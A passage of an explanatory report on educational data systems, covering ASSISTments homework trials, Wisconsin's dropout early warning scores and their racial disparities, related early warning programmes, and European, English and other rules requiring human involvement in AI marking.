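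The percentage is harder to interpret. If 39% of a class get a problem right, the lesson may have been poor, the wording may have been confusing, or students may have rushed the homework. Students can also get the right answer by a faulty method or from a friend. The teacher has to decide whether to spend fifteen minutes on problem 4 while the 11 students who solved it wait, or to move on and return to the idea next week. A bad decision wastes part of a lesson, but she can notice it in the next homework, and no student gets a wrong grade because of it. The report covers work students have already done, unlike the flags in Wisconsin that predict a student's future, so she can check her interpretation by asking the class.

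A less obvious risk is that the report draws teachers' attention to whatever the program can mark. Teachers have to score written explanations themselves, and some teachers preferred to keep drawings and detailed working on paper. A teacher who planned every lesson from the report's grid could neglect skills it doesn't show.

### The Maine and North Carolina trials

Roschelle, Feng and colleagues (2016), in *Online Mathematics Homework Increases Student Achievement*, ran the first large trial in Maine, which gives every seventh-grader (about 12 years old) a laptop to take home. They paired schools of similar size and earlier scores and randomly chose one of each pair to use ASSISTments. Three schools had no partner, so the researchers assigned them separately. The other schools kept their usual homework and got the program two years later. Teachers had three days of training in the first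 summer and two in the second, and a coach visited most of them at least three times. The teachers practised for a year, and the researchers then tested the next year's students. The analysis covered 43 schools and 2,850 students.

On a standardised test that the publisher marked without knowing which schools had the program, the ASSISTments students scored 8.84 points higher, an effect size of 0.18. That would move an average student to about the 57th percentile (Roschelle and colleagues say the 58th). Later papers sometimes give 0.22 for this trial, which is roughly the effect size before adjusting for students' earlier results. The effect was larger for students in the weaker half (0.29) than for those in the stronger half (0.12).

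The replication in North Carolina had a larger and more varied sample. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Promising Long Term Effects of ASSISTments Online Math Homework Support*, randomly assigned 32 schools to the program and 31 to their usual practice. Students in the comparison schools had homework too. The researchers advised teachers there who had no homework policy to set at least 20 minutes on three nights a week, according to the Institute of Education Sciences, the US government's education research agency.

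Teachers again had a practice year, but the pandemic closed the schools in March 2020, during the year the study was meant to measure. Only 43% of the ASSISTments teachers continued the program remotely, and the state cancelled the test that the researchers had planned to use. The Hechinger Report explained that Arnold Ventures, a foundation, had already agreed to pay for an extra year, so the researchers instead used the state test that the students took at the end of eighth grade. By then the students had spent a year without the program, unless their new teachers used it.

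Among the 5,991 students with scores from both sixth and eighth grade, the effect was 0.10 in favour of ASSISTments. This is small, but it is unusual to detect any effect on a state test a year later. Arnold Ventures' *A Replication Randomized Controlled Trial (RCT) of ASSISTments* equates it to about 31% of the progress an eighth-grader normally makes in a year. What Works Clearinghouse's *Technology-Based Support Shows Promising Long-Term Impact on Math Learning* (2025), a US government review, found that the trial met the clearinghouse's standards without reservations.

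Overdeck Family Foundation's *Long-Term Effects of an Online Math Tool on U.S. Adolescents’ Achievement* gives the result as proficiency rates, 21.5% for the ASSISTments students and 15.8% for the others. If scores followed a bell curve and everyone had gained 0.10 standard deviations, the share would have risen only to about 18%. Perhaps students near the proficiency line gained more than the average, or the percentages are not adjusted for differences between the groups. The summary also reports marginal evidence that stronger students benefited more, the reverse of the result in Maine. Students of colour gained more than white students.

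Coaches who visit classrooms are expensive, so in the latest evaluation teachers instead discussed their reports in eight online meetings. Feng and colleagues planned to assign schools at random but could not recruit enough of them after the pandemic, so they matched each student with up to 51 others from a national database who had similar earlier scores and attended similar schools.

| | Maine | North Carolina | 24 states |
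|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Random, by school | Random, by school | Matched students |
| Schools using ASSISTments and comparison schools | 43 | 63 | 36, all using it |
| Students | 2,850 | 5,991 | 2,855 using it, plus matches |
| Time of test | End of the year of use | One year later | End of the year of use |
| Effect size | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.04, not statistically significant |

Feng and colleagues call the new version effective, but that is a generous description of an overall effect of 0.04. Students who began in the lower half nationally gained 0.10. One likely reason the overall effect was smaller than in Maine is that students used the program less, averaging about 340 problems and just under six hours in the year, compared with 967 problems and 14 hours. The matched students may also have had other maths software by then.

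These evaluations cannot show how much of the gain came from the teachers' reports, because students also got immediate feedback and teachers got training. Roschelle and colleagues describe a small earlier experiment in which 172 students typed their homework into a computer. The students who got feedback and guidance from it learned more than those who did not, so students probably get part of the benefit whatever the teacher does. Teachers did change their practice, however. Feng, Heffernan and colleagues (2023), in *Implementing and Evaluating ASSISTments Online Math Homework Support At large Scale*, found that the North Carolina teachers who had the program reviewed homework differently. A later analysis of the Maine data found that teachers aimed their lessons at what students needed, but could not establish that this had raised the scores.

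### Who opens the reports

A report can help teachers only if they open it. Between July 2023 and June 2024, 2,351 teachers set 121,890 assignments on ASSISTments and opened the reports for 54% of them.

| | Report opened | Report not opened |
|---|---|---|
| Students who started the assignment | 74.6% | 43.0% |
| Students who finished it | 62.7% | 31.1% |

These figures don't show that opening reports doubles the share of students who finish their homework. They describe the same assignment that the report covers, and a teacher has little reason to open a report on work that hardly anyone has started, so low participation may explain why some reports go unopened. Teachers who open reports may also be more conscientious or more experienced, or have smaller classes, and their students might finish more homework anyway.

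Researchers connected with the platform tried to avoid this problem with an experiment in autumn 2024. They could not make teachers read reports or forbid it, so when teachers new to ASSISTments had created their first assignment, a randomly chosen half saw a pop-up message encouraging them to look at the report. The researchers then compared what students did on the second assignment. Because the choice was random, the two groups of teachers should have been equally conscientious on average.

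The analysis covered 330 teachers who had set at least two assignments. Among those who saw the message, 75.3% opened the first report, compared with 62.8% of the rest. On average, 49% of the students in the first group finished the second assignment, compared with 41% in the other. If the message affected students only by getting teachers to open the report, the whole difference must come from the one teacher in eight who opened it because of the message. The effect of opening a report is then

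$$\frac{49 - 41}{75.3 - 62.8} = \frac{8}{12.5} = 0.64$$

or a rise of 64 percentage points in the share of students who finish. The researchers themselves think this is unrealistically large. The message changed too few teachers' behaviour to give a precise answer, and a statistical method suited to this situation puts the effect anywhere from 2 points to more than 100, which is impossible.

The evidence that there was any effect is also thin. The effect on finishing the second assignment was only just statistically significant (p = 0.044). When the researchers weighted students equally instead of teachers, the estimate fell to about 4 points and could easily have been due to chance. They found no reliable effect on whether students started the assignment, and almost no effect on how well they did compared with earlier students who had tried the same problems. If the five tests were independent,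 at least one would come out significant by luck more than a fifth of the time.

The most useful result for large classes is that teachers with more than 43 students in total opened the first report about three-quarters of the time, whether or not they saw the message. They may already have needed the reports to keep track of everyone. Since the message hardly changed what these teachers did, the experiment cannot show whether reading reports helped their students. The apparent benefit came from teachers with fewer students, and the researchers chose that split after seeing the data.

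### Opening a report and using it

In the evaluation across 24 states, teachers opened two-thirds of their reports on average, and students whose teachers opened more of them did not score detectably higher. Feng and colleagues also used surveys and teachers' logs to measure two ways teachers used data, whether from ASSISTments or elsewhere. One was reviewing students' work in class, for example by projecting the report or choosing which problems to go over. The other was changing later lessons or picking out students for individual help.

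Only the first was associated with higher scores. Each step up on a scale from 0 to 2 was associated with 1.59 more points on the end-of-year test, about 0.09 standard deviations. For the second, the difference was 0.05 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. A discussion of why 48 looked right reaches all 17 students who got the shirt problem wrong, while they still remember doing it. Changes to later lessons may come too late or vary too much for a survey to capture.

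These are correlations based on what 59 teachers said about themselves. As with the report-opening figures, teachers who lead good discussions of homework may be better teachers in other ways. Teachers who took a fuller part in the online meetings were no more likely to say that they used data in either way, so the meetings did not obviously encourage the habit.

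## Wisconsin: risk flags for students and what schools did with them

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) gave schools an estimate of each student's chance of finishing high school on time, in some cases nearly seven years ahead. Teachers could not check these estimates by asking the class, as they could with a report from ASSISTments. DEWS only flagged students. It did not mark their work, and schools made every decision about them.

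Such systems are common in the United States. In a federal survey, 52% of respondents had some version of one by the 2014–15 school year.

### From forty facts to one of three labels

According to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, students in grades 6 to 9 (about 11 to 15 years old) got a score based mainly on data from the previous school year, including attendance, days lost to suspension or expulsion, changes of school, and results in the state's English and maths tests. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, counted more than 40 facts per student, including race, gender, family income and the size of the school. Every year the state trained new models on the five most recent groups of students whose graduation results it knew.

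The score ran from 0 to 100 and stood for the percentage of similar students who had graduated on time in the past. The system added and subtracted a margin of error, about three points for nearly everyone, and compared the resulting range with a cut-off of 78.5. A student with a score of 72 had a range of 69 to 75, all below the cut-off, and was labelled "high risk". A score of 77 gave a range of 74 to 80, which included the cut-off, so the label was "moderate". A score of 85 was labelled "low" because its whole range was above the cut-off. Each year about 11% of students got the high label and 6% the moderate one.

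Staff who logged in saw the label beside the student's name, along with separate ratings for attendance, behaviour, changes of school and test scores. A student who had missed more than 20 days in a year, for example, got a high risk rating for attendance. The main users were high school counsellors, who went through the list of incoming ninth-graders to decide whom to look at first.

### Moving the cut-off

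The state set the cut-off at 78.5 early on, to get a sensible number of students into each category, but schools could set their own. In an invented example of that choice, a school has 1,000 students, 100 of whom will not graduate on time without help. The school flags everyone below the cut-off (ignoring the margin of error) and divides 100 hours of counselling equally among the flagged students.

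| Cut-off | Students flagged | Would not graduate | False alarms | Missed | Counselling per flagged student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 2.5 hours |
| 78.5 | 110 | 40 | 70 | 60 | 55 minutes |
| 90 | 250 | 65 | 185 | 35 | 24 minutes |

Raising the cut-off from 60 to 78.5 finds 20 more students who need help but adds 50 false alarms. Raising it again to 90 finds another 25 and adds 115 false alarms. No cut-off eliminates both missed students and false alarms, because some students with good records drop out and many with bad records graduate.

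The best cut-off depends on what the school does with the students it flags. An unnecessary phone call home does little harm, so a school that only makes calls can use the highest cut-off. An unnecessary place in a remedial class may keep a student out of a course she wanted. If 24 minutes of counselling does nobody much good, a school with few counsellors may help more students by using the lowest cut-off, even though it misses 80 of the 100.

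Wisconsin's results resemble the middle row. Nearly 97% of students labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labelled moderate risk and fewer than 70% of those labelled high risk. Combining these rates with the size of each category suggests that about half of the students who did not graduate on time had been labelled high risk, and roughly a third low risk. A counsellor who worked only from the top of the list would not have reached the low-risk group.

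### An accurate ranking with an uncertain effect

Among about 215,000 students who were in eighth grade after the system started, Perdomo and colleagues found that the scores put students in roughly the right order. When one student who graduated on time was compared with one who did not, the on-time graduate had the higher score about 80% of the time. The scores were too pessimistic, so a student with a 60 had a better than 60% chance of graduating on time. That matters little to a counsellor deciding whom to see first, but it could mislead anyone who took the number literally.

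A system can rank students well without its labels helping anyone, so the researchers tested the labels' effect with a regression discontinuity design. This method compares students just above and just below the cut-off between moderate and high risk. These students are almost identical except for their label, and the state advised schools to deal with high-risk students first. If the high-risk label brought useful help, graduation rates should jump at the cut-off.

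| Change of label | Estimated rise in on-time graduation | 95% interval | Students near the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate | 2.2 points | −2.7 to 7.1 | 2,746 |
| Moderate to high | 4.8 points | −2.0 to 11.6 | 1,888 |

A rise of 4.8 points would be a large effect, about the difference in graduation rates between Wisconsin schools at the 35th and 85th percentiles. About 7,000 of the roughly 65,000 students in each grade would have the high label, and if the estimate held for all of them, about 340 more students would graduate on time each year. But the interval includes zero, so the data are also consistent with the label having no effect.

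The sample was small because the analysis included only students within one point of the cut-off. The result therefore applies to borderline students and may not hold for someone with a score of 30. The analysis also compares students given one label with students given another, so it cannot show what would have happened if Wisconsin had never built the system.

### False alarms and race

In April 2023 The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, published an investigation of the system by the reporter Todd Feathers. He found that the predictions were wrong nearly three-quarters of the time, and significantly more often for Black and Hispanic students than for white students. *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), a follow-up in The Markup by two Black students from Cudahy High School near Milwaukee, repeats these figures.

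The first figure must refer only to the alarms, since nearly 97% of students labelled low-risk graduated on time. It roughly matches the finding that up to 70% of high-risk students graduated. Some of these alarms may not have been mistakes. The cut-off gave the high-risk label to students with up to a 75% predicted chance of graduating, so the state expected many of them to succeed. A student who graduated because the label brought her a tutor also counts as a false alarm, but by the estimate above this could explain only a few of them.

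The racial comparison seems to conflict with research by Perdomo and colleagues, who found that the scores were closer to the truth for non-white students. Among students with an 80% chance of graduating, the typical score was about 35 for white students and about 60 for non-white students.

Both findings can be true if they count different things. Suppose that 940 of 1,000 white students and 750 of 1,000 Black students graduate on time, which is close to Wisconsin's rates in 2019–20. The other figures are invented:

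| | White students | Black students |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 300 |
| Flagged but graduated | 42 | 180 |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 70% | 60% |
| Share of graduates who had been flagged | 4% | 24% |

A flag on a Black student is more likely to be correct here, but Black students who were going to graduate are also more than five times as likely to be flagged. The higher false alarm rate follows largely from the difference in graduation rates, and leaving race out of the model would not remove it if attendance and test scores also differ between the groups.

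Black and Hispanic students would more often get a discouraging label they did not deserve. They could also wait longer for help, because white students with the same real risk had lower scores, and a counsellor starting with the lowest scores would reach the white students first. Perdomo and colleagues could not tell whether this had widened the gap in graduation rates, but they thought the state should have corrected it.

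The state defended the system that spring, telling PBS Wisconsin that the point of using the past to predict the future was to change course in the present. *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report* (García Mathewson, 2023) reported that by September the state was studying its early warning systems and considering changes. A spokesman for the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction said it had been hearing concerns for some time. On 12 October the department removed the scores from the dashboards. In a letter to districts, it called this a pause to explore tools that would meet schools' current needs. It told schools to keep using their own data and did not mention race or the investigation.

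García Mathewson also reported that Kristin Woelfel of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, said that by law a government that treats people differently by race must have a compelling reason and use race as narrowly as possible. Preventing dropout is a compelling reason, but that defence is weaker if the system does not prevent dropout.

### What a label may do to a student

Maurice Newton, one of the two Cudahy students, wrote that the "high risk" label is "unmotivating to those students who are struggling". He and Mia Townsend learned about the system only when Feathers contacted them in their junior year, so the label cannot have discouraged them directly before then. But a label can affect a student who never sees it if it lowers what adults expect of her. Townsend describes a similar experience unrelated to the algorithm, when her counsellor would not recommend her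 for advanced courses because of her recent grades. She enrolled anyway, after Newton and her parents encouraged her, and was enjoying two of the courses when she wrote.

Testimony from two successful students can't show how often this happens. The comparison at the cut-off is better evidence, since a label that mainly discouraged students would have lowered their graduation rate. The estimated effect is positive, and the interval rules out an average loss much greater than two points for students moved from moderate to high risk. The average could still combine schools that helped the students they flagged with schools that only thought less of them.

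### Finding the schools instead of the students

Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether the state needed a score for each student at all. They trained one model on all the data for about 160,000 students, and another only on data about their schools and districts, such as average test scores, spending and local incomes. The second model gave the same score to all students with the same school and district data. The researchers then used each model to pick out the 11% at greatest risk among 40,000 other students. The on-time graduation rate was 61% among students picked with the full model and 68% among those picked with the school and district model.

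They argue that this difference hardly matters. If some form of help raises a student's chance of graduating by five points, it will do so whether the student starts at 61% or 68%, and the state gains the same number of graduates either way. The help would be wasted only on students who are almost certain to graduate.

The argument depends on the assumed effect of help. If help instead enables one in eight of the students who would otherwise fail to graduate to do so, the graduation rate rises by 4.9 points (an eighth of 39) in the group chosen by the full model and by 4.0 in the other group. Choosing students by individual scores then adds about a fifth more graduates. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth, because nobody has measured the help that Wisconsin students received.

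School targeting also misses struggling students at good schools. About 10% of the test group had less than a 90% chance of graduating, according to the full model, but went to schools that the simpler model did not pick. Perdomo and colleagues reply that those schools have fewer struggling students and so can give each one more time.

The practical case for targeting schools is strong in Wisconsin, where five of more than 500 high schools account for 10% of the state's dropouts. Over two-thirds of the students at these five schools are Black or Hispanic, and over 90% qualify for free or reduced-price lunches. The state could identify the schools without using anyone's race or disciplinary record, and could give them smaller classes or better buildings, which flagging individual students could not do. Perdomo and colleagues warn that the result may not hold in places with a different geography,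 such as New York City.

### What happened after the label

The state recorded which districts logged in. From 2018 to 2021, about two-thirds did so at least once a year, and use was higher in larger and poorer districts. A single visit was enough to download every score, so a log-in shows only that someone could have read them.

The state published an action guide and ran training, but it left each school to decide what help, if any, should follow a label. "High risk" might lead to tutoring in one school, a talk with a counsellor in another and nothing in a third. Clune and Knowles (2016) recognised this problem in *Delivery of State-provided Predictive Analytics to Schools*, seven years before the pause, and Jared Knowles had built the system. They cite an unpublished survey of middle school principals that found a weak link between the scores and any help. They also concede that the state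 could do little to make schools act, because it could supply the data and offer training but had no rewards, penalties or extra money to go with them.

As a remedy, Perdomo and colleagues proposed a dashboard where schools would enter the help they had assigned to each student and could add or remove names. Letting schools change the names would have been useful because their own lists of students at risk did not fully match the state's. The entries would have given the state a record of what schools did. Without that record, the researchers could estimate the effect of a label but not of tutoring or counselling, and schools had no way to learn from each other which kind of help had worked.

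### A programme that starts with a team

The model Clune and Knowles wanted to borrow, the Early Warning Intervention and Monitoring System, includes a procedure for using the flags. A school sets up a team and loads its data. The team looks at which students have flags, finds out why, assigns help, follows the students' progress and reviews the process at the end of the year.

*Getting students on track for graduation* (Faria, Sorensen and colleagues, 2017) tested the Early Warning Intervention and Monitoring System in 73 high schools in three Midwestern states. Thirty-seven schools, chosen at random, used it in 2014–15, while the other 36 carried on as usual and got it a year later. The study followed 37,671 students in their first or second year of high school.

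| Share of students who | Schools using it | Other schools |
|---|---|---|
| Missed at least 10% of school time | 10% | 14% |
| Failed at least one course | 21% | 26% |
| Had a grade average of 2.0 or lower | 17% | 19% (not statistically significant) |
| Got suspended | 9% | 9% |
| Had too few credits to graduate on time | 14% | 14% |

The results for absence and course failure are encouraging, because both are warning signs of dropping out. It is less clear how the programme produced them. Faria and colleagues found that schools using it did not review data more often than other schools or offer more kinds of help, though they were more likely to have a team responsible for students at risk. *Early Warning Intervention and Monitoring System*, a summary by REL Midwest, the federally funded laboratory that ran the trial, reports that only two schools carried out the full procedure at a moderate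 or high level, and eight gave up during the year. Schools had trouble importing their data, lost trained staff and had too little time.

Course failures may also have fallen because some teachers, knowing that an F would raise a flag, gave a D instead. There is no evidence that this happened, but it would help explain why fewer students failed courses while just as many were short of credits. Absence is harder to adjust in this way, so the result for absence is more convincing. The trial was too short to measure graduation.

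### Guatemala: instructions with and without a list

Wisconsin gave schools a list of names and left the response to them. A trial in Guatemala separated the two. Nearly 40% of the country's sixth-graders drop out before finishing ninth grade, and many leave between primary and lower secondary school. Haimovich, Vazquez and Adelman (2021), in *Scalable Early Warning Systems for School Dropout Prevention*, randomly divided about 4,000 primary schools into four groups:

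- The first got a half-day of training for the principal and the sixth-grade teacher, a short manual, and a letter from the education minister.
- The second got the same and a list of the students whom a statistical model considered most likely to drop out.
- The third got all of that and small reminders to keep the subject on the staff's minds.
- The fourth got nothing.

In the training, staff practised explaining to students how much more people earn if they stay in school. They also learned where to find scholarship forms and why poor families might need help filling them in.

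Dropout fell by 1.3 percentage points in the schools offered the programme, from a base of about 36%. The three versions reduced dropout by 1.1 to 1.5 points, so adding the list of names to the training had no detectable further effect. The programme cost $2.91 per student, or roughly $220 for each student it kept in school, which is cheap even though the effect is modest.

This does not prove that lists are useless, because not every school took part as planned and some in the comparison group obtained the material, which would make any difference harder to detect. Staff were also told in training to concentrate on students at risk and to use their own judgement about who they were. Sixth-grade teachers may already know most of what a list would contain. The gains came mainly from higher-risk students, and principals in all three groups reported directing much more of their effort at such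 students.

An older Guatemalan scheme required schools to flag students at risk, but they flagged fewer than 5% of those who later dropped out between primary and secondary school. Staff may have recognised more of these students than they flagged. Haimovich and colleagues point out that every flag created several administrative tasks for the principal and teachers. Some had probably learned that the easiest way to avoid the paperwork was not to flag anyone.

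### Montana and the Northern Mariana Islands

Montana's system, which is free for the state's schools, leaves out race and family income. It calculates each student's risk of dropping out from attendance, in-school suspensions, grades, credits and changes of school, and flags students as "at risk" from 0.15 and "extremely at risk" from 0.35. *Montana Early Warning System for Dropout Prevention* (Clausen, Stoddard and Hill, 2026) compares the change in graduation after schools adopted the system with the trend elsewhere in the state. Students did better in schools that used it intensively, uploading new data about once a quarter.

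However, schools chose whether to join and how often to upload data, and principals who update the scores every quarter are probably organised in other ways too. The lead author works for the state office that runs the system. In interviews, staff at intensive users described sharing the data with teachers and counsellors and putting relationships with students first. One principal called the data "just a small picture of the bigger picture" of each child.

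At other schools, the flags often led to no action. In the survey, 39% of the schools using the system used no data when deciding how to help students, and Clausen and colleagues wondered whether those schools were helping anyone. Only 23% of the staff they contacted replied, and the 39% leaves out people who ignored both the system and the survey.

In the Northern Mariana Islands, a US territory in the Pacific, all nine public elementary schools use an early warning system for reading. D'Amelio, Erichsen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Use of an Early Warning System*, surveyed the schools' teams and interviewed their leaders about the 2023–24 school year. The schools said they generally followed the same seven steps as the Midwestern programme, but they differed in how they used the online platform and assigned help. Some felt that the tests did not match the new curriculum,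 and they had a lot of data to review. The study did not measure whether pupils' reading improved.

School officials there worried instead about how many pupils were getting extra small-group teaching. Staff said it was a large majority, though such teaching usually goes to 5–10% of a school. In 2021 only 43% of third-graders had met the reading benchmark, so a flag for poor reading would pick out more than half the class. A flag that common doesn't help a teacher choose whom to help, and the ordinary lessons probably need to change. Perdomo and colleagues make much the same argument about Wisconsin's five schools.

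### Simple flags or a complicated score

The Midwestern programme flagged students with rules that a teacher could apply with a calculator, such as missing a tenth of school time or failing any course. Wisconsin used state-of-the-art machine learning on more than 40 facts. None of these trials compared the two approaches by how many students graduated, so any comparison has to be indirect.

The reported share of false alarms is much lower for simple flags than for Wisconsin's system. Clausen and colleagues cite a review by Balfanz and Byrnes, who found in several studies that between a fifth and a third of the students identified as at risk graduated without further help. In Wisconsin, up to 70% of the high-risk group graduated. But early studies of simple flags took place in Chicago and Philadelphia, in schools where far more students dropped out, and any flag is right more often where dropping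 out is more common. Wisconsin's cut-off also placed students with a fairly good chance of graduating in the high-risk group.

The stronger argument for simple flags is that they suggest a response. When a student is flagged for absence, the school knows to find out why the student is away. The school can also raise the flag within weeks, while Wisconsin's scores relied on the previous year's records. A score of 71 doesn't suggest what to do, though the separate ratings beside it did to some extent. Knowles, who built Wisconsin's system, says in *On Early Warning Systems in Education* that analysts should ask whether a model is accurate enough to be useful, and that most research measures only how accurate it is.

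The harder problem was finding help that works, and better prediction would not have solved it. *Unpacking Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in a Large-Scale Dropout-Prevention Experiment* reports a randomised trial of a well-established support programme with 2,528 students in two poor urban districts. The programme's overall effect on graduation was small and not statistically significant. If that is typical, a school could flag the right students, enrol them all in a respected programme, and still see little change in graduation rates.

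### Checking a flag and checking a mark

A teacher who doubts a computer's mark can reread the essay, but a counsellor who doubts a risk label can't check it the same way, because it predicts an event years away. She can ask about the absences and talk to the student, and she may learn something the model did not have. If the student gets help and later graduates, nobody can tell whether the flag was wrong or the help worked.

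Some checks that suit marking are therefore no use here. A school cannot plant wrong predictions among the real ones, as it can with marks, because nobody knows the right predictions beforehand. The rate at which counsellors override the labels would not show how good their judgement is either. The evidence has to come from groups of students, as it did at Wisconsin's cut-off and in Guatemala.

The arithmetic of the cut-off applies to marking. In the invented class of 150, two in three of the scripts routed to the teacher were false alarms, about the same as in Wisconsin. Each one took her ten minutes but did the student no harm, because a second reading doesn't label anyone. A school that routes scripts can therefore accept many more false alarms than one that labels children, as long as it has the staff to read them.

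Guatemala's unused flags also have a parallel in marking. If a university makes a lecturer write a justification when she changes the computer's mark but not when she accepts it, she will probably change fewer marks. The low number of changes will then look like evidence that the computer is accurate.

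## Who must make the final decision: rules in the European Union, England, New York City, Singapore and New Zealand

The University of Michigan and Wisconsin's schools decided for themselves what staff should do with a computer's output. Legislators and regulators have begun to make that decision for institutions, and nearly all want a person to make the final decision on a mark. They differ in how much work that person has to do, and New Zealand's exam authority lets the computer's score stand for some students.

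### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act, which became law in 2024, places its heaviest duties on uses of AI that it classes as high-risk. These include systems "intended to be used to evaluate learning outcomes" (quoted in Media and Learning, 2026). The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* explains that such systems can shape a person's education and career, and so their ability to earn a living. Badly designed systems can also repeat old patterns of discrimination.

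A program is not exempt from these duties just because a teacher makes the final decision. The Commission's examples of high-risk programs include those that only propose grades, if the work counts towards a final evaluation. They also include a learning assistant that mainly gives students feedback, if teachers use its reports when deciding end-of-year grades. In the Brazilian trial, teachers could choose whether the practice scores counted towards the course grade. In the EU, a program sold with that option would probably be high-risk.

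The Act exempts some systems that do only a minor part of the job. The Commission's examples are a calculator that averages marks a student already has, a tool that checks a draft exam for ambiguous wording, and one that looks for unusual patterns in a teacher's past marking. The last resembles using the computer as a second reader, but it checks marks a teacher has already given. A program that reads each essay and gives its own mark before the result is final would be harder to exempt. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes in *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* that the Commission issued its classification guidelines as a draft, so these boundaries could change.

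Article 14 of the Act deals with human oversight. In the text published as the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. The people assigned to do so must be able, as far as is appropriate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it goes wrong;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the article calls automation bias;
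- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the output, or override or reverse it;
- stop the system.

A school could provide all of these abilities without anyone reading an essay. The same article is much stricter about identifying people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Apart from some exceptions for police and border control, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The article does not require a similar check on exam marks.

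Automation bias may be the smaller part of the problem, since in the Greek experiment the wrong mark influenced teachers far more than the AI label did. The article allows developers to hide a suggested mark until teachers have chosen their own, but does not require it.

Other articles give students information they could use in a complaint. A school that uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about people must tell those people that it does. Anyone seriously harmed by a decision can ask what part the system played and what the main reasons for the decision were. Schools must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, and these might show how long a teacher had an essay open before approving its mark.

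None of these duties applies to marking programs yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an EU amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It postponed the start date for education and the other listed uses to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

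### Decisions made solely by a computer

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to exam answers, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2017 that a candidate's answers are personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. That right probably covers final exam grades but not homework scores.

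An organisation can still let a computer decide if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can give their own view, contest the result and insist that a human steps in. Where a law authorises the decision, the law must include suitable safeguards.

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a school whose teachers approve every mark can argue that it doesn't apply. European data protection authorities say that a token approval does not count and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice went further in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, ruling that a computer-generated credit score can itself be the automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on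 it when deciding whether to lend. A student could argue the same about a program's marks if the teacher hardly ever changes them, but it is uncertain how far a ruling about credit applies to schools.

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but rewrote Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the Act, a decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it.

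### England's exams: a marker must be a person

Ofqual regulates about 240 organisations that award some 11 million certificates a year. In September 2023 it wrote to all of them to confirm that using AI as the sole marker of students' work breaks its rules (Ofqual, 2024). The rules require human judgement in marking decisions. Ofqual also thought that bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency could make the results unfair.

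The first reason is that Ofqual defines an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of ...", as quoted in *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*, a notice from one awarding organisation, Gateway Qualifications. A model is not a person, however accurate it becomes, so the ban holds until Ofqual changes its rules. The ban also covers work that schools and colleges mark themselves.

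The second reason depends on evidence. In *Using AI in marking* (January 2026), Ofqual described AI as "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking". The GCSE study by Fox and colleagues has since weakened the objection about accuracy, at least for short mock exam answers, because the best models agreed with examiners more closely than the examiners agreed with each other. Ofqual also argues that students must be able to challenge a mark, which is hard if nobody can explain how the computer reached it. But a reviewer can reread the script without that explanation, as Texas does when it rescores an essay.

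Ofqual updated its policy on 16 July 2026, but the regulatory approach "remains the same", according to a notice passed on to teachers of deaf children in BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, so the ban on AI as the sole marker still stood.

The ban still allows some uses of computers in marking. Ofqual does not count a program as AI if human experts fix the marking rules and the program cannot go beyond them, so an exam board could use something like Texas's lists of accepted short answers. Ofqual also supports research into using AI to check human marking and train new markers. City & Guilds, which awards vocational qualifications, lets colleges use AI to help with marking, but under its *Using AI with confidence*, assessors remain fully accountable for the marks and feedback they give.

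The hard cases lie between these. In *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for Ofqual, Williamson (2026) considers using AI as the main marker while people re-mark all the answers, re-mark some, or only monitor the statistics. Williamson considers using AI as the main marker non-compliant too, which would rule out the Texas system. But Williamson leaves open how much human involvement is enough, calling it a "key regulatory question", and warns that reviewing marks properly may use up the time the AI saved.

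### Academic judgement in university complaints

Ofqual does not regulate university degrees. A student in England or Wales whose university has rejected a complaint about a mark can take it to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA). Under the Higher Education Act 2004, the OIA cannot consider any part of a complaint that concerns academic judgement. A student can complain that the university lost an essay or ignored its own rules, but not that an essay marked 58 should have received 62.

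*AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card*, published on the higher education news site Wonkhe on 13 October 2026, argues that AI marking could weaken this protection. Its author, Jim Dickinson, cites the OIA's definition of academic judgement, which covers matters where "the opinion of an academic expert is essential". A judgement does not qualify just because an academic made it. The law stops students from challenging an expert's view, but they can still dispute whether an expert formed one, because who or what decided the mark is a question of fact that the OIA can investigate.

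One case has come close to this. An MBA student complained that AI had written the feedback on a dissertation, and the university denied it. In a summary published in July 2025, the OIA found it reasonable to give the marker's account more weight than an AI detector's result. Dickinson points out that this account would be different if the university had made AI a formal part of marking.

Universities usually answer that an academic checks and approves every mark. Dickinson replies that the automated score becomes the default, and that it saves time only if the academic does not properly rethink each mark, in which case the judgement is no longer the academic's.

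That last step is too strong. An expert who reads an essay, looks at a suggested 62 and agrees with it has still formed a view, even if the 62 influenced her. Universities have long accepted marks from second markers who could see the first mark. The argument is much stronger against an academic who approved forty essays in ten minutes, which marking software can record. A student who won the argument might not get a better mark, since the likely remedy is for a person to mark the essay properly.

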